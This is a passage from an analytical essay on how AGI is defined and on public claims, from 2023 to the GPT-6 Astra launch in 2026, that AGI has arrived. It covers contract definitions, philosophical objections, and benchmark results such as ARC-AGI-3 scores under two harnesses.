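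In 2024, TechCrunch reported a financial definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give its threshold as 100 billion dollars in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A general system would fail this test if OpenAI gave it away or sold it at a loss to win customers.

OpenAI and Microsoft tried a different solution in October 2025, when OpenAI was restructuring its for-profit business. According to Investor.bg's *Microsoft губи ексклузивния си достъп до технологията на OpenAI*, the new terms required a panel of experts to confirm any declaration of AGI before Microsoft's exclusive access ended. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so it had less to lose from such a declaration. The panel removed the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to decide what AGI meant.

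They never had to, because the companies dropped the clause in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed limit. Exame adds that the panel is gone and that OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI if it achieves it.

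The Decoder reports that the new talks began because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared that this would break their existing agreement. The difficulty of defining AGI in a contract was probably part of the reason too. The two companies had argued about it for months, and in Exame's view Microsoft was glad to stop depending on something so hard to prove. They replaced the clause with dates and a payment limit, which are much easier to enforce than any definition of intelligence.

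### Is generality relative to a choice of tasks?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and how much time, memory and computing power the system may use.

Suppose a system succeeds at 95 per cent of writing tasks and 20 per cent of map-reading tasks. It would score 87.5 per cent on a test with nine writing tasks for every map-reading task, but 57.5 per cent on a test split evenly between the two. Majumdar holds that there is no neutral mixture of tasks that could settle which figure is right. He argues that appealing to "human level" does not help because people differ in education, culture and the tools they use, and are themselves adapted to a rather narrow range of tasks.

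He also argues that AGI is fragile, because a tiny change in the mixture of tasks can take the property away. Imagine a rule that allows a system to fail on 5 per cent of tasks, and a system that fails on 4.9 per cent. If 0.2 per cent of the tasks are replaced by ones that it cannot do, its failure rate becomes

$$0.998 \times 4.9\% + 0.2\% \approx 5.1\%$$

and it is no longer AGI.

Defenders of AGI can accept the first argument without giving up the concept. The word "tall" is useful even though its meaning depends on whether the person is a child or a basketball player. Burnell and colleagues specify a group of people and a set of faculties, and Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value. Legg and Hutter's measure gives every environment an explicit weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still defines progress in AI using a hypothetical Legg–Hutter score, while allowing for some other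 very broad set of tasks. These choices are debatable and can change whether a system counts as AGI, but once someone has made them, the claim that a system is AGI has a definite meaning. Majumdar is right that public announcements of AGI usually omit these choices.

The argument from fragility mainly affects definitions with a sharp threshold. If 0.2 per cent of the tasks change, the average score can change by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the verdict flips only if the system was already that close to the threshold. This is a reason to report a score or a level, as the newer definitions do. It is more worrying when performance collapses after small changes to every task, as GPT-3's did when Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet in its letter puzzles. Testers can look for this weakness by varying the questions, and a system that still does well has given some evidence of ability.

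Majumdar also argues that no program could correctly determine, for every system, whether it is AGI, and that a system could not certify itself. He relies on results like Rice's theorem, by which no program can determine whether every other program has a given nontrivial property of behaviour. The theorem also applies to accounting software, which companies test and then use. Morris and colleagues suggest the same approach for AGI. If testers keep adding new tasks and the system keeps passing, any remaining failures may be too unusual to matter in practice.

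If a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random, its true failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, because a system that failed more often would pass them all less than 5 per cent of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). Majumdar's main point also applies here, since somebody has to decide which collection of tasks to draw from.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun of New York University, proposed a different goal for the field in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that AGI usually means doing what people can do, and that people are not general. Evolution made humans good at what helped them survive, such as walking and seeing, and people cannot notice what they are unable to do. On this view, Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is good at chess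 only by the low standards of our species, because programs that are not especially hard to write beat him easily.

They conclude that the existing definitions fail in one of three ways. Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because no finite machine could do well in every computable environment. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because those abilities are not general. The Charter's definition cannot be assessed, because the list of valuable work keeps growing.

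Their replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can do useful things that humans can't. The main measure is how quickly a system learns a new task. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a specialised system can devote all its resources to a few tasks instead of spreading them over many.

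Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

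That answer seems right about unlimited resources, but most definitions of AGI don't require them. Goertzel, who popularised the term, never used "general" to mean that a system could do anything. The word is used the same way in "general hospital", which describes a hospital that treats many conditions but doesn't treat horses. People are very general compared with Stockfish, and a machine with a similar range to people would differ enough from a chess program to need its own word. Levels of AGI likewise requires a human standard on most cognitive tasks, which is far less than success in every computable environment.

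The new goal has some of the old problems. Someone has to decide which tasks are "important", that list will keep growing, and a test of how quickly a system learns still needs a selection of new tasks. The goal is also more demanding than many definitions of AGI, because it requires exceeding humans, while Level 2 requires only matching the median skilled adult. Almost anyone would call a single system that could learn to do everything important general, though the people proposing the goal would not.

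GPT-3's results are mixed evidence on specialisation. The best fine-tuned system beat GPT-3 on the language tasks of SuperGLUE, but GPT-3 beat a much smaller fine-tuned model on general knowledge. Specialising helps most when the specialised and general models have the same size and computing power. They seldom do when revenue from millions of customers can fund much more training for one general model.

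The emphasis on learning is the more valuable part of the proposal and is close to Chollet's definition. GPT-3 looks less impressive by this standard than it does in the table of levels, because it could pick up a letter puzzle from its prompt but retained none of what it learned for the next user.

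## Claims that AGI has arrived, from 2023 to GPT-6 Astra

The first serious claims that AGI exists relied on breadth, which a system can have without learning quickly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude were already AGI, even though these chatbots invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower and less reliable than later ones but is considered the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run loops and conditional instructions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected later AI to improve in the same way on the 2023 models, which they considered already general.

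### GPT-3 and the argument from breadth

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five ways in which the models of 2023 were general. GPT-3 had some of them in 2020:

| Kind of generality | What it covers | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Anything people have written about online | Yes |
| Tasks | Answering questions, summarising, translating, explaining and so on | Many text tasks, at very uneven levels |
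| Modalities | Text and images, and in some systems sound and video | Text only |
| Languages | Conversation in dozens of languages | Partly: about 93 per cent of its training text was English |
| Instructability | New tasks from a description or from examples | Often from examples, much less from a description |

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also set a higher standard, writing that the best models performed competently at almost any information task people can do, provided that someone can pose it in words and score the answer. GPT-3 did not meet that standard. For example, it failed at comparing word meanings and at five-digit sums, though later models do much better at both. The two writers did not include GPT-3 among their examples.

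In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas put the date earlier. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. Like Branwen and Chalmers in 2020, he thinks that predicting text well requires knowledge of the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. Musser points out that language and reasoning are separate in people, since some patients who lose the ability to speak through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that they aren't separate in language models, so the set of tasks one could ask of a model becomes open-ended.

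This is the strongest form of the claim about GPT-3, because it doesn't require a model to do its tasks well. But a system that accepts any question may not give useful answers. A Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a random reply when shaken, accepts yes-or-no questions on every subject, and nobody would call it general. The argument therefore needs some minimum level of performance, even a low one.

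Any such minimum makes it hard to single out GPT-3. GPT-2 already took tasks in ordinary text and did better than chance on some of them, so if that is enough, AGI arrived by 2019. If a system has to be competent, AGI arrived after GPT-3. GPT-3 would be the first AGI only under a minimum that it met and GPT-2 did not. One could defend such a minimum, since developers built products on GPT-3 and OpenAI had described GPT-2 as far from usable, but it would be a standard of usefulness more than of generality.

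Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe a discontinuity in how engineers make narrow and general systems. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers planned for, while a general one can also do others. GPT-2 was general in this sense too. They cite Schaeffer and colleagues on performance and conclude that general intelligence increases gradually, which means it doesn't begin at a particular model size.

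They put most weight on in-context learning, because it lets a model go beyond the tasks in its training text to any task that someone can describe. That is a good reason to call a model general, but there is only limited evidence that it applies to GPT-3. The later experiments with wrong and swapped labels suggest that GPT-3 used its examples mostly to recognise familiar tasks.

Marcus (2023) replied to the essay about a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He compared the essay with earlier predictions, such as Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. That is a reason for caution, but a failed forecast from the 1960s doesn't show whether a 2023 model meets a given definition. People were still making the argument from breadth in January 2026, when Willison (2026) quoted the writer Robin Sloan, who holds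 that AGI is here because every earlier AI system had a particular purpose and language models turned out not to have one.

### "Sparks" of AGI

Morris and colleagues note that some experts made a weaker claim in 2023, seeing only "sparks" of AGI in the newest models. The word comes from a paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research about an early version of GPT-4. They used a 1994 definition from a group of psychologists, which describes intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. They tested GPT-4 on problems they devised, such as writing code that draws a unicorn, and judged it to be an early and still incomplete AGI.

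The main objection is to the method. Outsiders could not repeat the tests, because the public had no access to that version of GPT-4. They also could not check whether its training data contained similar problems, because OpenAI had not published the data. Like Marcus and Davis's collection of GPT-3's failures, a collection of striking successes doesn't show how often a model gets things right.

### The comment in Nature

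In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models have human-level general intelligence. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, they started from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They think any exact threshold is arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases without one.

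Chen and colleagues compare models with individual people, who make mistakes and are ignorant of most subjects. Erika Johnson, in an article for their university, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation. In March 2025, judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, for the human 73 per cent of the time. The middle tier includes winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that very few people reach the third.

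Some objections concern the definition. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that they treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same. Chen and colleagues could fix this by explicitly excluding physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

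A deeper disagreement is about whether behaviour is enough to show intelligence. Chen and colleagues point out that we judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces their position to functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that a large enough table of ready-made answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He argues that we can trust behaviour in people because we know they produce it in roughly the way we do.

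Language models can't be tables of that kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of just 20 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A model with billions of parameters has to compute its answers in some more compact way. Maudlin anticipated this reply and said that his point was conceptual: good answers do not guarantee intelligence, however large or small the system is. He is right about that, but it doesn't follow that the compact method inside a language model is unintelligent. Legg and Hutter would also reject his premise, since they were willing to call the table intelligent.

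In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we need the concept of intelligence to explain what people do because we don't fully know how the mind works. For language models, he says, we already have a sufficient explanation, which is that engineers optimised them to predict tokens. This explanation seems too thin, because it tells us why a model exists but not why the model solves one problem and fails at the next. Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the abilities arose. Vannacci's argument would also seem to imply that a complete theory of the brain would make people less intelligent, which is odd.

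Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer objections like these by calling a criticism prescriptive if it requires AGI to work in a certain way as well as pass the test. They think people who find a test insufficient should improve it.

*Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the longer version of another reply in *Nature* and puts more weight on evidence. It describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour can come from different processes. The experimenters found this difference by comparing answers, so a better behavioural test can reveal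 it.

They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Such a small gain would be surprising if machines could already do most human work, but productivity also depends on how many firms adopt them. Their history is also only partly right, because they treat economic definitions of AGI as a late departure from the original idea of flexible competence, whereas Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people at work.

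### "AGI has arrived"

Executives have usually been less careful than academics about definitions. Earlier in 2026, according to R&D World, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. He had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia. A billion-dollar app could owe as much to luck and fashion as to intelligence, and a narrow program might produce one. At about the same time, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived.

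OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Brockman told journalists it was reasonable to feel the world was now in "the AGI era", and that people might later date the creation of AGI to this model. According to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, when journalists pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left the verdict to them, though he personally thought Astra qualified. OpenAI's launch page made no such claim, and Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

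Three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he mentioned in the same post that Astra had been trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, so he was also advertising his own product. *La AGI ha llegado* (Expansión, 2026) points out that Huang didn't define AGI this time.

OpenAI's own Charter offers one obvious standard. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra came closer than any earlier OpenAI model to the autonomy that the Charter requires. It completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. But Astra completed only 41.4 per cent of the workflows in AutomationBench, which involve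 several steps across office software, and that is far too few for an employer to leave it unsupervised. These scores don't compare Astra with people who do such work for a living, so they can't show that it outperforms them, as the Charter also requires.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

In a later interview, reported by Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Brockman emphasized how well a system learns and adapts. The best evidence about that comes from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. It consists of small turn-based games, and players aren't told the rules or the goal. They have to find out by trial what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

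ARC-AGI-3 scores players on how many actions they take as well as on whether they finish a game. The number of actions is a rough measure of how much experience a player needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, which is fairly demanding because it excludes people who gave up.

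When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, every leading system scored below 1 per cent, as Buntz reports. Astra's results six months later depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Every move is a separate request to the model. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress the record of a long game. The scores are percentages, for different settings of how much Astra reasons before each move:

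| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with reasoning off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter run also cost less. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens, presumably because Astra didn't have to work things out again after every move.

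Both scores are correct. The standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, so it is better for comparing models. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gives only the 99.9 per cent score and says that Astra "saturates" the test. A widely repeated comparison set that score against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the other harness. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize did not test people who had to rely on notes alone, but it still expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

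Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that an early draft of the announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, while the published page gave 99.9. ARC Prize's results list both scores, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI therefore seems to have picked the best of several settings, but this made little difference here, since the worst scored 96.7. The choice of harness affected the score about ten times as much as the choice of effort setting.

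Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. In its notes, Astra recorded the positions of objects and the rules of the game in a shorthand of its own and used it to plan its moves, which may explain how it did so well.

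By Chollet's definition this is much better evidence of intelligence than anything from GPT-3, because the games were unfamiliar and the test counts the experience Astra needed within each one, though not the experience from its training. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its reason is that the games are closed worlds with fixed goals and rules that never change at random, whereas real problems are messier and often have no clear end. When it launched the test, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales adds that the test measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, and doubts that any single test will ever measure all of it.

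### Which tests Astra has taken

On 10 September 2026 AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The society, which is linked to the research community that adopted the term "AGI", began by noting that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It found direct results for Astra in some areas and only indirect evidence in others:

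| Test | What it asks | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics | 97.6 per cent |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions, with tools | 57.2 per cent |
| Turing's imitation game | Converse like a person | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something that the designers can't account for | Results from earlier GPT models only |

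The society also lists tests that require a body, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra works through a computer and would need a robot to attempt this. Nilsson's employment test is on the list too, but office benchmarks cover only parts of jobs.

According to Diario TI, the society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI. It distinguished between Astra failing a test and never having been given it. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it.

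The comparison includes ten tasks from a bet. At the end of 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Gary Marcus will give 2,000 dollars to charity, and that otherwise Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, will give 20,000. On those terms Brundage breaks even if his probability $p$ of winning satisfies

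$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1 - p), \qquad p = \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

so he was very confident in AI's progress. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten, in a post that the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes.

Some of the tasks require more than human-level ability. A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post pointed out that three of them require a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks to pass, which means doing at least one of these three. Almost no human could pass, so failing wouldn't show that a system was below human level. Passing would still be strong evidence of generality, because the tasks differ so much from one another.

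*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, makes the same complaint about the ten tasks. Forrester classifies Astra as an early form of competent AGI, based on its learning, collaboration and tool-building. But it concedes that Astra's learning lasts only for a session, that its collaboration is unreliable and that it needs close supervision. A system with those limits would not meet the autonomy requirement in the Charter's definition.

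### What critics say is still missing

The limit Astra most clearly shares with GPT-3 is that neither learns to do a job better by doing it for a month. A commenter on Daily Nous compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe trouble forming new memories, and argued that such patients do not lack general intelligence. That argument is reasonable if AGI means the ability to reason about many subjects, but it works less well if AGI is defined by the work a system can do.

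Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who helped establish the idea of AGI, objects to how much data and computing power current models need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn and reason much better. Chen and colleagues answer such objections with an analogy: a chess master who needed ten years to become good plays as well as one who needed a year. The two are equal at chess, but most people would expect the second player to learn Go faster. Chen and colleagues are treating intelligence as skill, which is what Chollet and Bach dispute.

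Astra may use far more energy than a human brain, based on ARC Prize's figures. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session of games takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity. Astra's best run cost nearly 19,000 dollars, but that is the price of using the model for the whole test rather than the cost of its electricity, so the two amounts are not directly comparable.

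Marcus's main complaint is about reliability. In an October 2025 lecture he gave examples of models that could not label the parts of an elephant or drew five hands when he asked for three. Brockman agreed in 2026 that the technology was "very jagged", superhuman at some tasks and poor at some basic ones. Walsh said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Independent tests of Astra were mixed. Live Science reported that the firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as GPT-5.6 Sol at launch, and found that it had become worse at customer support and at reasoning over long documents. OpenAI measured the rate of made-up answers at 4.2 per cent, while Artificial Analysis measured it at 51 per cent on a different test.

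Chen and colleagues reply that people also misremember things and assert them confidently. But another commenter on Daily Nous observed that a professor can usually tell you which subjects they know less well, so you know when to check. GPT-3 was badly calibrated in this sense. Agüera y Arcas answers that a model can call on other programs to make up for its weaknesses. This helps with arithmetic and looking up facts, but the model still has to detect when it needs them.

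Goertzel, who has used Astra, says that it is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Before Astra, Quattrociocchi and colleagues similarly attributed language models' proofs of open problems mainly to fast search and recombination of known techniques. Chen and colleagues would answer that general intelligence does not require the highest kind of originality, which they place in their top tier. Goertzel's test also sets a high bar, because a system that could do everything he can do, and nothing more, would already match an expert in AI research.
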